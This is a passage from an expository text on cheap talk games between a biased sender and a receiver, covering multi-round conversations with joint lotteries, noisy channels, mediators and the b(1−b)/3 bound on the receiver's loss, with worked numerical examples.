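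| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0308 |
| 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.0302 |
| 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0300 |
| 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.0302 |
| 1 | 0.30 | never used | 0.0308 |

In the last row, the lottery always stops the talk, which gives the one-message equilibrium again. Any stopping probability between about 0.18 and 1 improves on that equilibrium.

For smaller biases the same design uses more intervals. Goltsman and colleagues describe the general version, in which a sender who reports a low state always goes on to give a more exact interval, and only a sender who reports a high state faces the lottery. The cutoffs lie at 2b, 8b, 18b and so on, except for the last one, which applies only if the talk continues. With b = 1/20, the sender first says whether the state is below 0.4. If it is, he then says whether it is below 0.1. If the state is not below 0.4, the lottery ends the talk with probability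 5/8, and otherwise he says whether the state is below 0.6.

We can check the indifference conditions as before. Type 0.1 wants 0.15, halfway between the actions 0.05 and 0.25. Type 0.4 wants 0.45 and loses 0.04 if he gets 0.25. If he claims a higher state, he gets 0.7 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, so his expected loss is also 0.04. Type 0.6 wants 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. The receiver's expected loss is 0.01583, about 0.6 per cent less than the 0.01593 in the best one-message equilibrium.

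With the best choice of odds, the receiver's loss in this design is b(1 − b)/3. At some isolated biases, a single message already achieves that loss. When b = 1/8, the one-message equilibrium has its cutoff at 1/4, which equals 2b, and the design's lottery would always stop the talk. When b = 1/18, one message can distinguish three intervals with cutoffs at 2b and 8b, and a second round again adds nothing. As b rises from 1/18 to 1/8, the stopping probability rises from 0 to 1. The same pattern repeats between 1/32 and 1/18 with one more interval, and so on for smaller biases. These isolated cases are one reason Krishna and Morgan's claim includes the word "almost". The proportional saving is greatest at b = 1/12, where the second round reduces the loss by one-twelfth, from 0.0278 to 0.0255.

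When the bias exceeds 1/8, this design stops being useful and a different conversation is needed. Wolitzky notes that equilibria of this form still exist above 1/8 but are less efficient than the best one-message equilibrium. Chen and colleagues put the upper limit for these equilibria at 1/4, where single messages also stop conveying anything.

### When one message conveys nothing

In Krishna and Morgan's other construction, the sender separates the middle of the range from the two ends. Later papers call this the non-monotonic equilibrium and call the one with the cutoff at 0.2 the monotonic equilibrium.

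Take b = 0.3. No single message is informative at this bias, so the receiver would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.0833. With two rounds, the following is an equilibrium (the numbers are rounded):

1. The sender says "middle" if the state lies between 0.036 and 0.977. The talk ends, and the receiver chooses 0.506.
2. Otherwise he says "extreme", and the joint lottery stops the talk with probability 0.74. If it does, the receiver knows only that the state is close to 0 or close to 1. She chooses 0.398, the average of the states that remain. It is below one-half because the group at the bottom is larger than the group at the top.
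3. If the talk goes on, the sender says "low" or "high", and she chooses 0.018 or 0.988.

The sender thus has three options. He cares only about the average and variance of the action, so a short table is enough to compare them.

| What the sender says | Action if the talk stops | Action if it goes on | Average action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extreme", then "low" | 0.398 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.028 |
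| "Middle" | 0.506 | – | 0.506 | 0 |
| "Extreme", then "high" | 0.398 | 0.988 | 0.551 | 0.067 |

Type 0.036 wants the action 0.336. He loses (0.506 − 0.336)², or about 0.029, by saying "middle", and 0.028 + (0.300 − 0.336)², also about 0.029, by saying "extreme" and then "low". Type 0.977 wants 1.277, which is higher than any action he could get, and loses about 0.59 whether he says "middle" or "extreme" and then "high". Types between these two cutoffs prefer "middle". Type 0.5, for example, loses 0.086 by saying "middle" and would lose 0.129 by saying "extreme" and then "high". If the talk goes on, types near 0 have no reason to say "high", because 0.988 is much further from what they want than 0.018 is.

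Senders at the two extremes accept the gamble for opposite reasons. A sender near 0 wants an action of about 0.3, so he hopes the talk will stop, because he prefers 0.398 to either 0.506 or 0.018. A sender near 1 hopes it will go on, so that he can get 0.988. The scheme needs both groups, because the high types raise the action after "stop" enough for the low types to accept the gamble, and the low types lower it enough to deter most of the senders who would like to claim a high state. Wolitzky's account of extreme types who confess to avoid risk therefore fits the monotonic equilibrium better than this one, in which the extreme types take the risk and all the others avoid it.

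The receiver's loss is 0.0792, about 5 per cent less than without communication. In 94 per cent of cases the sender says "middle", and the receiver shifts her action only from 0.5 to 0.506. Nearly nine-tenths of her gain comes from the 1.5 per cent of cases in which the state is extreme and the lottery lets the sender say which end it is at.

As in the monotonic equilibrium, three adjustable parts must satisfy two indifference conditions, so there is a range of solutions. Cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.959 with a stopping probability of about 0.86 also form an equilibrium, but give the receiver a loss of 0.0803. To three decimal places, the best cutoffs in the range are 0.036 and 0.977.

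The improvement varies a good deal with the bias. The two-round figures below are from the monotonic equilibrium for biases up to 1/8 and from the best non-monotonic equilibrium for larger biases.

| Bias | Loss with one message | Loss with two rounds | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0255 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 3% |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 6% |
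| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0792 | 5% |

Among these biases, the second round helps most at 0.25, the smallest bias at which a single message conveys nothing. The extra round still recovers about a sixth of the loss there.

Two rounds also allow other patterns, such as an example by Chen and colleagues for b = 0.2 in which each of the sender's first messages covers two separate intervals, and the lottery can let him say more after either message. One message covers the states from 0 to 0.02 and from 0.179 to 0.88, and the other covers the rest. The indifference conditions hold, but the receiver's loss is about 0.067, more than the 0.061 she could get from a single message. Chen and colleagues conjecture that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, no equilibrium with two rounds of messages beats the best non-monotonic equilibrium.

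### Why the design fails above 1/√8

The non-monotonic equilibrium exists only if b is at most 1/√8, or about 0.354. Chen and colleagues explain this limit by considering what happens as the bias grows. More and more types say "middle", so the lower cutoff approaches 0, the upper one approaches 1, and the action after "middle" approaches 1/2. The two end groups become tiny, but one can still be much larger than the other. The action after "stop", α, could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1.

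Let λ be the stopping probability. If the talk goes on, type 0 gets an action of almost 0 and type 1 gets an action of almost 1, so each misses what he wants by b. For both to be indifferent between "middle" and "extreme", we need

(1/2 − b)² = λ(α − b)² + (1 − λ)b² for type 0,

(1/2 + b)² = λ(1 + b − α)² + (1 − λ)b² for type 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b = λ(1 + 2b − 2α). Together with either of the original equations, this yields

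λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b²) and α = 1/2 − 1/(4b) + 2b.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so 4b² ≤ 1 − 4b², which gives b ≤ 1/√8.

The low types are the main reason. At b = 0.35, type 0 wants the action 0.35. Saying "middle" gives him 0.5, which is only 0.15 too high, while revealing that the state is 0 gives him an action that is 0.35 too low. He will say "extreme" only if he is very unlikely to have to reveal himself, and the formula gives a stopping probability of 0.96. At b = 1/√8, this probability reaches 1 and α reaches 1/2. The talk then always stops, and the receiver chooses 1/2 whatever the sender said, as in babbling. With a still larger bias, type 0 would not say "extreme" even if the talk were certain to stop.

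The calculation sets a limit only for this design. Wolitzky wrote in his 2024 notes that, as far as he knew, it was unknown whether any informative conversation exists when the bias is above 1/√8.

### The temptation to keep talking

Both constructions require the parties to stop talking when the lottery comes out "stop", but at that moment they have good reason to continue, and nothing prevents them from doing so. In the example with b = 1/10, suppose that the sender has said "above" and the lottery has come out "stop". The receiver now believes that the state lies between 0.2 and 1, and her expected loss is 0.053. If she asked whether the state was below 0.4 and got an honest answer, her expected loss would fall to 0.023. The sender's expected loss, averaged over the remaining states, would fall by the same amount, from 0.063 to 0.033. Only the types between 0.35 and 0.55, a quarter of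 those who say "above", prefer the action 0.6 to what they would get by talking further.

But if both expect to ignore the lottery, the scheme fails. Type 0.2 can then get 0.3, the action he wants, for certain by saying "above" and "below 0.4", instead of losing 0.04. Every type between 0.1 and 0.2 gains from the same lie. Reinterpreting the answers doesn't help, since no three-interval equilibrium exists at this bias.

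Obeying the lottery seems even stranger in the non-monotonic equilibrium. At b = 0.3, a receiver who hears "extreme" and must then stop knows that the state is either below 0.036 or above 0.977. She chooses 0.398, which is certain to be at least 0.36 away from the truth. Her expected loss is about 0.22, and it would fall below 0.0001 if the sender truthfully told her whether the state was low or high. But if the sender expected to have to tell her, low types would no longer say "extreme". Type 0.036 would lose 0.10 by revealing that the state is low and only 0.029 by saying "middle". Without the low types, "extreme" would mean "high", too many senders would want to say it, and the receiver would again learn nothing.

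The threat of being cut off is credible in the usual game-theoretic sense, even without a binding promise, because silence after "stop" is itself an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues note that babbling can follow any history of a conversation. Neither party can restart it alone.

This answers the charge that the construction is inconsistent, but it doesn't give much reason to expect real people to behave this way. In the one-message game, researchers dismiss babbling as implausible when a more informative equilibrium is available, yet Krishna and Morgan's constructions require the parties to babble in that same situation. If people always find the most informative way to talk, they will also do so after the lottery comes up "stop", and the scheme fails.

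When b = 1/10, babbling fails the selection test of Chen, Kartik and Sobel both at the start of the game and after "above" and "stop". The test rejects an equilibrium if the lowest type would gain by proving his type. After "above" and "stop", the lowest remaining type is 0.2. Under babbling, the receiver chooses 0.6 and he loses 0.09. If he could prove his type, the receiver would choose 0.2 and he would lose only 0.01. The test was designed for single messages, so using it in the middle of a conversation is an extension, but it is hard to see why it should apply at the start and not later.

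The test doesn't reject the silence at b = 0.3. Type 0 gets 0.398 there, close to the 0.3 he wants, and would be worse off if he proved that the state was 0. A different objection is that the receiver has to ignore a believable statement to preserve the equilibrium. After "stop", a sender near 1 could say, "The state is at the top." The receiver would have good reason to believe him, since a sender near 0 wants about 0.3 and would much rather keep 0.398 than get 0.988.

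The parties don't have to obey every "stop" result, however. The chance that the talk will really end deters the low types, and at b = 1/10 any such chance between about 0.18 and 1 improves on a single message. Suppose both know that they will talk on after half of all "stop" results, independently of the state. A lottery that says "stop" with probability 8/9 then ends the talk 4/9 of the time, which restores the original equilibrium. If they kept the original odds but adjusted the cutoffs, they could ignore almost 60 per cent of the stops before losing the advantage over one message. No choice of odds helps if they always talk on.

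An interruption that neither party can undo would remove the difficulty. For example, a phone line could fail with probability 4/9 just after the sender's first answer. If it fails and the decision can't wait, the receiver has to choose 0.6 even if she would like to hear more. The sender knows this when he answers, so the incentives are the same as in the lottery, and no one has to choose to stay silent. The randomness then comes from the phone line rather than from what the parties say.

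## The upper limit set by noise and mediation (2007–2009)

An unreliable channel can help even when the sender speaks only once. Roger Myerson gave an example in a 1991 book, using a game with two states and three actions in which reliable messages convey nothing. The sender instead has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and he releases it in just one of the two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state, but if it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never released. Both players do better than they would with a reliable messenger.

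Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, credit Myerson with the idea and apply it to the Crawford–Sobel model. In their version, the receiver gets the sender's message with probability 1 − ε and a randomly drawn message with probability ε, and she can't tell which she has received. They find that in the uniform–quadratic case, for almost every bias below 1/2, a small amount of noise leaves both parties better off on average than they would be in any equilibrium without noise.

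Their example for b = 1/10 uses ε = 1/126. They note that it would work the same way with lost letters, and that version is easier to follow. One letter in 126 gets lost. The sender sends nothing if the state is below 0.04, writes "middle" if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and writes "high" if it is above 0.32.

A receiver who gets a letter chooses the midpoint of the range it describes, which is 0.18 for "middle" and 0.66 for "high". If no letter comes, the state is probably below 0.04, but there is a 16 per cent chance that a letter was sent and lost. Lost letters are rare, but the chance is this high because states below 0.04 are rare too. The average state when no letter comes is 0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.52 = 0.1, so she chooses 0.1.

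If the sender's letter gets lost, the receiver chooses 0.1, just as if the sender had written nothing. The sender can therefore decide what to write as if the letter were sure to arrive. Type 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.18, and type 0.32 wants 0.42, which is halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. Both cutoffs therefore hold, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.0300, down from 0.0308 with a perfect channel.

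### The cost of noise and its effect on incentives

Blume and colleagues divide the change in the receiver's loss into three parts. They start from the best equilibrium with a perfect channel and make one change at a time.

| Situation at b = 1/10 | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Perfect channel, two intervals | 0.0308 |
| The sender reports three intervals instead, and every message arrives | 0.0280 |
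| With probability 1/126 the receiver learns nothing, and she knows when this happens | 0.0285 |
| She doesn't know when it happens | 0.0300 |

The more detailed reports reduce the loss by 0.0028. The direct effect of noise, which is that some information goes missing, adds back only 0.0004. What Blume and colleagues call the distortion effect adds another 0.0015. When no letter arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it was lost or the sender never wrote one, so she hedges by choosing 0.1, which is too high for a sender whose state is below 0.04.

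The hedging also makes the detailed reports possible. If the receiver could recognise a lost letter, she would respond to deliberate silence with 0.02. Every type above 0 would then rather write "middle" and get 0.18, and the three intervals would collapse. Since noise prevents her from recognising lost letters, she responds to silence with 0.1, which is what type 0 wants and close to what the other low types want. The noise brings her response to low reports closer to what the sender wants, which reduces his temptation to exaggerate.

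This benefit exists only because the parties disagree. If b were 0, the sender could reveal the state exactly over a perfect channel, so noise could only do harm. With noise, the lowest expected loss the parties could achieve would be ε/12.

At b = 1/10, this design beats the perfect channel only if fewer than about 2.5 per cent of letters get lost, and the best rate is one in 126. When the bias is at least 1/4 but less than 1/2, a perfect channel conveys nothing, and Blume and colleagues show that any error rate below 100 per cent is an improvement. More noise can also produce more intervals. At b = 1/10, an error rate of about 9.6 per cent or more allows an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. But equilibria with more intervals are not always better for the receiver, because the errors themselves make her worse off.

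The two-round equilibrium at b = 1/10 gives the receiver the same loss as the letter scheme but, unlike that scheme, it depends on the sender's risk aversion. If the sender's loss were the plain distance between the action and the one he wants, he would still choose whichever letter led to the nearer action, and the receiver's loss under the letter scheme would still be 0.0300.

To address the objection that real channels rarely have exactly the right error rate, Blume and colleagues consider a channel on which some messages are more reliable than others. The sender can then use messages with suitable error rates for the higher intervals and spread the lowest types over all the remaining messages. If some message has the ideal error rate, and error rates vary smoothly from message to message, the receiver's loss can be made arbitrarily close to the loss under ideal noise.

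### Why a mediator can copy any conversation

A noisy channel is a crude kind of mediator. Goltsman and colleagues consider mediators in general, meaning neutral parties who hear the sender in private and then recommend an action that the receiver is free to reject. A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any conversation between the sender and receiver, so no conversation can do better than the best mediator.

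A mediator can simulate any equilibrium conversation, whatever its length and however many joint lotteries it uses. The mediator asks the sender for the state, then plays out the conversation alone, following both parties' equilibrium strategies and making all the random draws. The mediator then tells the receiver only which action she would have chosen.

The sender has no reason to lie to the mediator. Lying would get him the mix of actions meant for some other type, which he could already have got in the conversation by imitating that type throughout. The receiver has no reason to disobey either. For example, in the conversation she would have chosen 0.3 only after exchanges that left her with an average state of 0.3. She no longer knows which of those exchanges took place, but the average over all of them is still 0.3. This argument, which game theorists call the revelation principle,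 also applies to noisy channels.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. A mediator can hide part of what the sender says from the receiver, who would hear all of it in a conversation. Some mediated outcomes may therefore be impossible to achieve in any conversation.

### How the bound follows

Goltsman and colleagues found that in the uniform–quadratic case, two requirements almost completely determine the receiver's payoff: the sender must be willing to tell the mediator the truth, and the receiver must be willing to follow the recommendation. Here U(θ) is the expected payoff of a sender of type θ (the negative of his expected loss), V is the receiver's expected payoff, ȳ(θ) is the average action after a report of θ, and var(y) is the overall variance of the recommended action.

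The sender's honesty links the payoffs of neighbouring types. An honest type already has his best report, so a slight change in the report makes almost no difference to him. As the state rises, his payoff therefore changes only because the action he wants is rising, and with squared losses it changes at the rate 2(ȳ(θ) − θ − b). Adding up these changes from 0 to θ gives

U(θ) = U(0) + 2 ∫₀^θ (ȳ(t) − t − b) dt.

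The receiver's best reply adds a second set of conditions. She follows a recommendation only if it equals the average state given that recommendation. The average action must therefore be 1/2, and the covariance of the action with the state must equal var(y). Since the state has variance 1/12, her payoff is

V = var(y) − 1/12.

The more the recommendations vary, the more she learns from them. Averaging the sender's equation over all states and using the two conditions on the action gives

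E[U] = U(0) + 1/6 − b − 2 var(y).

As in the one-message game, the sender's expected payoff is the receiver's minus b², so E[U] = V − b². Replacing var(y) with V + 1/12 leaves a single equation for V, whose solution is

V = [U(0) − b(1 − b)]/3.

The lowest type's payoff thus determines the receiver's payoff. Goltsman and colleagues compare this to revenue equivalence in auction theory, where the seller's revenue depends on the lowest type's payoff and on who gets the good. Here the lowest type's payoff is enough, because the receiver's freedom to disobey restricts the actions a mediator can recommend.

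A payoff of this kind can't be positive, so U(0) is at most 0 and the receiver's loss is at least

b(1 − b)/3.

A mediator reaches this bound exactly when type 0 gets the action b for certain.

We can check the formula against the equilibria for b = 1/10. Under babbling, type 0 gets action 0.5 and loses 0.16, so the receiver loses (0.09 + 0.16)/3 = 0.0833. In the best one-message equilibrium, he gets 0.15 and loses 0.0025, so she loses 0.0308. With lost letters or two rounds of talk, he gets exactly the 0.1 he wants and she loses 0.0300, which neither more noise nor more rounds can reduce.

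The bound applies only if the receiver is free to disobey. Goltsman and colleagues also consider an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The best arbitrator adds no noise and gives the sender the action he wants, up to a ceiling of 1 − b. At b = 0.3, the receiver's loss is 0.054 under the best arbitrator and 0.070 under the best mediator. She does better under the arbitrator because she can't exploit what she learns, which makes the sender more willing to reveal it.

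### The best rule at b = 0.3

A single message conveys nothing at b = 0.3, but a mediator can help by using a rule with one cutoff and two recommendations. The sender reports the state to the mediator. If the reported state is below 0.133, the mediator recommends 0.3. If it is above 0.133, the mediator recommends 0.567 with probability 0.865 and 0.3 with probability 0.135.

The receiver hears 0.567 only when the state is above 0.133. The state averages 0.567 in that range, so she accepts the recommendation. She hears 0.3 a quarter of the time. In 53 per cent of those cases the state is below 0.133 and averages 0.067, and in the other 47 per cent it is above 0.133 and averages 0.567. The overall average is 0.3, so she accepts that recommendation too.

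Type 0.133 wants 0.433, halfway between 0.3 and 0.567, so he is indifferent between a low report and a high one. Lower types prefer the low report, and higher types prefer the high one. Type 0 gets exactly the 0.3 he wants, so the rule reaches the bound, and the receiver's loss is 0.3 × 0.7/3 = 0.070.

If the mediator passed on every report unchanged, the receiver would respond to a low report with 0.067 and to a high one with 0.567. A sender just below the cutoff wants about 0.43, so they would claim a high state. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for any bias below 1/2, every optimal mediator must randomize after some reports, except at the isolated biases where a single message already reaches the bound.

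For smaller biases the mediator distinguishes more intervals, but the rule has the same form. With some probability the mediator recommends b whatever the sender reports, and otherwise recommends an action that depends on the interval. This is the lost-letter scheme with the best error rate, so the noise Blume and colleagues proposed is already optimal. For b up to 1/8, the two-round equilibrium reaches the same bound, so it is optimal too.

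Like the parties to a joint lottery, the mediator must follow the random rule even when breaking it would help the receiver. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, suggest an automated program, such as a smart contract, as one way to commit to the rule. The sender and receiver must also not talk directly after the recommendation, since a receiver who hears 0.3 has good reason to ask what the sender reported.

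### How much there is to gain

The bound shows how much any form of communication could improve on a single message.

| Bias | Loss with one message | Lowest possible loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01593 | 0.01583 | 0.6% |
| 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0255 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 3% |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 16% |
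| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 4% |

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the exact gap between the two losses. If the best one-message equilibrium has N intervals, the gap is

(2N²b − 1)²/(12N²).

This follows from the formula for V. In the one-message equilibrium, type 0 gets the midpoint of the lowest interval, which differs from his preferred action, b, by 1/(2N) − Nb. The gap is one-third of the square of that difference. It vanishes when b = 1/(2N²), because type 0 then gets his preferred action from a single message. These values of b include the isolated biases, such as 1/8 and 1/18, where a second round adds nothing.

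Between these points the gap rises and falls. When the bias b is at most 1/4, the midpoint of the lowest interval differs from b by at most b, so the receiver can reduce her one-message loss by at most a fraction b. If the bias is 0.05, no mediator, channel or conversation can reduce her loss by more than 5 per cent, and the largest reduction actually possible is 0.6 per cent. The largest reduction overall is 25 per cent, at b = 1/4, and the best two-round equilibrium achieves about two-thirds of it.

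At b = 1/2 the bound equals the loss from babbling. For larger biases, type 0 can no longer get the action he wants. Goltsman and colleagues show that even an arbitrator with binding authority could then do no better than choose 1/2 every time, so no form of communication helps.

### When conversation alone can reach the bound

In their third theorem, Goltsman and colleagues show when the parties can do without a mediator. A conversation with a fixed, finite number of rounds can reach the bound if b is at most 1/8, but not if b is strictly between 1/8 and 1/2. If b is 1/2 or more, babbling does as well as anything else.

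The result for small biases follows from the two-round equilibrium, in which type 0 always gets the action b. The proof for larger biases is by contradiction. If some finite conversation gave type 0 the action b for certain, another type would want to lie.

The proof first determines which other types get b for certain. If one type is willing to swap a sure b for some gamble, every higher type strictly prefers the gamble, because higher types want higher actions. The types who get b for certain must therefore form an interval that starts at 0.

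A mediator can sometimes give b to higher types as well, as in the rule for b = 0.3, but a finite conversation can't. Suppose a joint lottery decided whether some higher types joined the low types in getting b. The lottery is independent of the state, so the same types are still possible whatever its result. If the group that got b reached further up after one result than after the other, its average state would be higher. But the receiver chooses b only when the average state is b, so the two groups must be the same. Goltsman and colleagues apply this argument backward from the last round to show that the types who get b are exactly those between 0 and 2b.

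A sender just below 2b wants an action of almost 3b but gets b, so he misses by almost 2b. If he imitated the types above 2b, the receiver would believe that the state lies between 2b and 1, where the average is 1/2 + b. If he always gave the answer that kept her estimate lowest, her final action would lie between 2b and 1/2 + b. He would then miss by at most about b if the action was too low, or 1/2 − 2b if it was too high. When b is greater than 1/8, both are less than 2b, so he would lie.

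At b = 0.2, for example, types up to 0.4 would have to accept the action 0.2. A sender just below 0.4 wants almost 0.6. By claiming a higher state, he could guarantee an action between 0.4 and 0.7, which would miss his preferred action by at most about 0.2 instead of 0.4.

The proof works back from a final round, so it doesn't cover conversations without a deadline. Goltsman and colleagues expected the result to hold for these too, but they couldn't rule out that a conversation certain to end eventually, but with no limit on its length, could match a mediator. In games with finitely many states, talk without a deadline can sometimes achieve what no fixed number of rounds can, so this is a real gap in the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show how close a finite conversation can come to the bound when b is between 1/8 and 1/2.

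For other games, *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) finds that a mediator never improves on a long conversation when the receiver has only two possible actions, but can make both parties better off when she has three. In the uniform–quadratic case, the parties can also reach the bound with one message and no mediator if a device gives them suitable private signals before the sender learns the state. Andreas Blume showed this in 2012, according to *The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022).

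### When the bias varies with the state

Alonso and Rantakari found that the gain from mediation depends on how the bias varies with the state as well as on its size. In one class of games, the sender and receiver agree completely in some state and disagree more as the state moves away from it. A single direct message can then serve the receiver as well as any mediator could.

Suppose the state is uniform on [0,1] and the sender wants the action 9θ/8. The parties agree at 0, and the bias grows to 1/8 at the top. One message can support infinitely many intervals, with cutoffs at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Type 1/2 wants 9/16, which is halfway between 3/8 and 3/4, the midpoints of the intervals on either side. The same holds at every other cutoff, with all the numbers scaled down. The intervals shrink towards 0, so type 0 gets exactly what he wants.

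In this class too, the receiver's payoff depends only on an extreme type's payoff, so she can't do better than this equilibrium. Her loss is 1/84 (about 0.012), and further rounds, noise or a mediator would not reduce it. Alonso and Rantakari point out that such games exist for any average level of conflict, so a large average bias doesn't by itself imply that a longer conversation would help.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

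In many cases, the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. A seller wants to make sales whatever the product is like, and a lobbyist wants a policy adopted whatever its merits. Corrao and Dai compare what such a sender can achieve by talking directly, through a mediator, or through a mediator who can verify the state.

Their main example has a seller and three potential buyers. The product suits either two of them (the pair) or only the third. Each buyer will buy if the chance that it suits him is at least 1/3. Everyone initially thinks that it suits the pair with probability 3/4, so without further information the pair buy, the third buyer doesn't, and the seller makes two sales. If the chance that it suits the third buyer rose to 1/3, all three would buy. If they learned that it suited only him, only he would buy.

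The seller can't average more than two sales through direct talk. He would always send whichever message sold the most, so every message he uses must produce the same expected sales. Corrao and Dai note that a longer conversation doesn't raise the highest payoff such a sender can get, a result they attribute to earlier work.

An online platform that can't check the seller's claims can still help him by following this rule:

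- If he reports that the product suits the pair, the platform announces this half the time and otherwise makes no comment.
- If he reports that it suits the third buyer, the platform announces this a quarter of the time and otherwise makes no comment.

When the platform makes no comment, the chance that the product suits the third buyer is exactly 1/3, so all three buy. The first report gives the seller an even chance of two or three sales, and the second gives him three sales with probability 3/4 and one with probability 1/4. Both average 2.5, so he has no reason to lie. The occasional announcement that reduces his sales from three to one keeps the second report from being too attractive.

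A platform that could verify the state wouldn't need this penalty. It could stay silent whenever the product suited the third buyer and two-thirds of the time when it suited the pair, for an average of 2.75 sales. Corrao and Dai prove that if verification would give the sender more than direct talk does, it would also give him more than any mediator who can't verify reports.

Their proof examines how the sender's payoff relates to the receiver's belief. Direct talk requires the payoff to be the same after every message. With a mediator, the payoff can vary, as long as it isn't correlated with the belief, since a correlation would make one report better for the sender than another. If the payoff does vary, a mediator who could verify the state could make the high-payoff outcomes more likely and the low-payoff ones less likely without changing the average belief. This would raise the sender's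 payoff, so the original outcome can't have been the best available with verification.

Corrao and Dai also find that, apart from some borderline cases, a mediator helps such a sender only if moving the receiver's belief in some direction first raises the sender's payoff above what direct talk gives him and then lowers it below that level. In the example, sales go from two to three to one as the buyers become more confident that the product suits the third buyer. If the sender's payoff only rose with that confidence, the mediator would have no unfavourable outcome to balance the favourable one.

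### Why random outcomes are inefficient

The lotteries in these schemes help with incentives, but they usually make the outcome inefficient. An outcome is efficient if no other assignment of actions to states would make one player better off on average without hurting another. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) find that with finitely many actions and a continuously distributed state, an efficient outcome almost never involves randomness, except for special combinations of payoffs. With finitely many states, an efficient outcome can involve some randomness, but the number of actions used in each state, summed over all states, must generally be less than the number of players plus the number of states.

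The three-state conversation described earlier is an example. With two players and three states, the total should be below five, but the conversation uses three actions in each of states 1 and 2 and one in state 3, for a total of seven. The waste is visible in state 1, where a misleading vague report sometimes leads the receiver to choose D, which gives her 0 and the sender 3. Action B would give her 8 and him the same 3.

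Arieli and colleagues compare each outcome with everything the players could achieve by assigning an action to each state, whether or not the sender would be willing to tell the truth and the receiver would be willing to take the assigned action. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that noise helps, because a random outcome can be the best that the players' incentives allow and still fall short of what they could achieve if incentives were not a problem.

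The uniform–quadratic case has infinitely many actions, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the waste is easy to measure there. In the best rule for b = 0.3, a sender above the cutoff faces a lottery between 0.567 and 0.3, averaging 0.531. Replacing the lottery with 0.531 for certain would reduce both parties' expected losses by about 0.007. But then only types below 0.133 would get the recommendation 0.3, so the receiver would choose 0.067 instead, and many of those types would claim a higher state.

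## Whether more than two rounds help (after 2009)

At biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator. In 2009, Goltsman and colleagues couldn't say whether adding rounds beyond the second would at least come closer. In a 2017 working paper, Yi Chen and three members of that group find that further rounds do help at biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), and that the gains never stop completely, though they are tiny.

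### Conversations with only one way to continue

According to *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart's general theorem about long conversations is too abstract to yield an algorithm for determining whether a mediator would improve on conversation, even for specific classes of games. Chen and colleagues add that applying the theorem's method to the uniform–quadratic case looks as difficult as finding all the equilibria directly, so they study a simpler class of conversations, which they call straight talk.

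In each round of straight talk, the sender chooses between two messages, one of which ends the conversation, meaning that both parties babble from then on. If he sends the other, the parties hold a joint lottery with two possible results, one of which also ends the conversation. The odds of the lottery can differ from round to round. The conversation reaches round ten only if, in each of the first nine rounds, the sender sends the continuing message and the lottery comes out in favor of continuing.

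Both of Krishna and Morgan's constructions fit this pattern, as does the four-point loop used to show why some conversations can't have a deadline. Forges's job-market example doesn't fit, because some of its lotteries lead to more talk whatever the outcome.

### A three-round equilibrium

The example that Chen and colleagues give for b = 1/4 extends the non-monotonic equilibrium by one round. With rounded numbers, it runs as follows:

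1. The sender says "middle" if the state lies between 0.078 and 0.97. The talk ends, and the receiver chooses 0.524.
2. Otherwise he says "extreme", and a lottery ends the talk with probability 0.54. If it does, the receiver knows only that the state is below 0.078 or above 0.97, and she chooses about 0.30.
3. If the talk goes on, the sender says "high" if the state lies between 0.97 and 0.99. The talk ends, and she chooses 0.98.
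4. Otherwise he says "not yet", and a second lottery ends the talk with probability 0.006. If it does, she knows that the state is below 0.078 or above 0.99, and she chooses about 0.15.
5. If the talk goes on again, he says whether the state is at the bottom or the top, and she chooses 0.039 or 0.995.

The first-round incentives are much the same as in the two-round version. Type 0.078 wants the action 0.328 and expects to lose 0.038 whether he says "middle" or "extreme". Type 0.97 wants 1.22 and expects to lose 0.484 either way.

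The new cutoff is 0.99, and a sender of this type wants 1.24. If he says "high", he gets 0.98 and loses 0.068. If he waits and the talk continues, he gets 0.995 and loses 0.060, which is about 0.008 less. But if the second lottery ends the talk, he gets 0.15 and loses about 1.19. The extra loss if the talk ends is about 150 times the gain if it continues, so a chance of less than 1 per cent that it ends is enough to make him indifferent between saying "high" and waiting.

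Types just below 0.99 speak and types just above it wait. Waiting leads to a slightly higher average action (0.989 instead of 0.98) but adds some risk. The risk lowers every type's expected payoff by the same amount, while the higher average benefits types who want a higher action more. Types near 0 also wait, because 0.98 is far above the action they want. They would prefer the second lottery to end the talk, since they prefer an action of 0.15 to one of 0.039.

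Chen and colleagues prove that in all informative straight talk with b above 1/4, a middle interval of types leaves first. This interval is at least 2b long, and its midpoint lies above one-half. After that, the next types to leave are always the lowest ones remaining in one of the two end groups. When b is between 1/8 and 1/4, an interval at the bottom or the top of the range can leave first, and the remaining types then follow the same pattern.

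### Why extra rounds don't help above 1/√8

For every bias from 1/8 to 1/√8, there are informative straight-talk equilibria of any length from two rounds up. Chen and colleagues prove that when the bias is above 1/√8, no straight talk that ends in finite time can be informative. The two-round design has the same limit, so adding rounds doesn't raise it.
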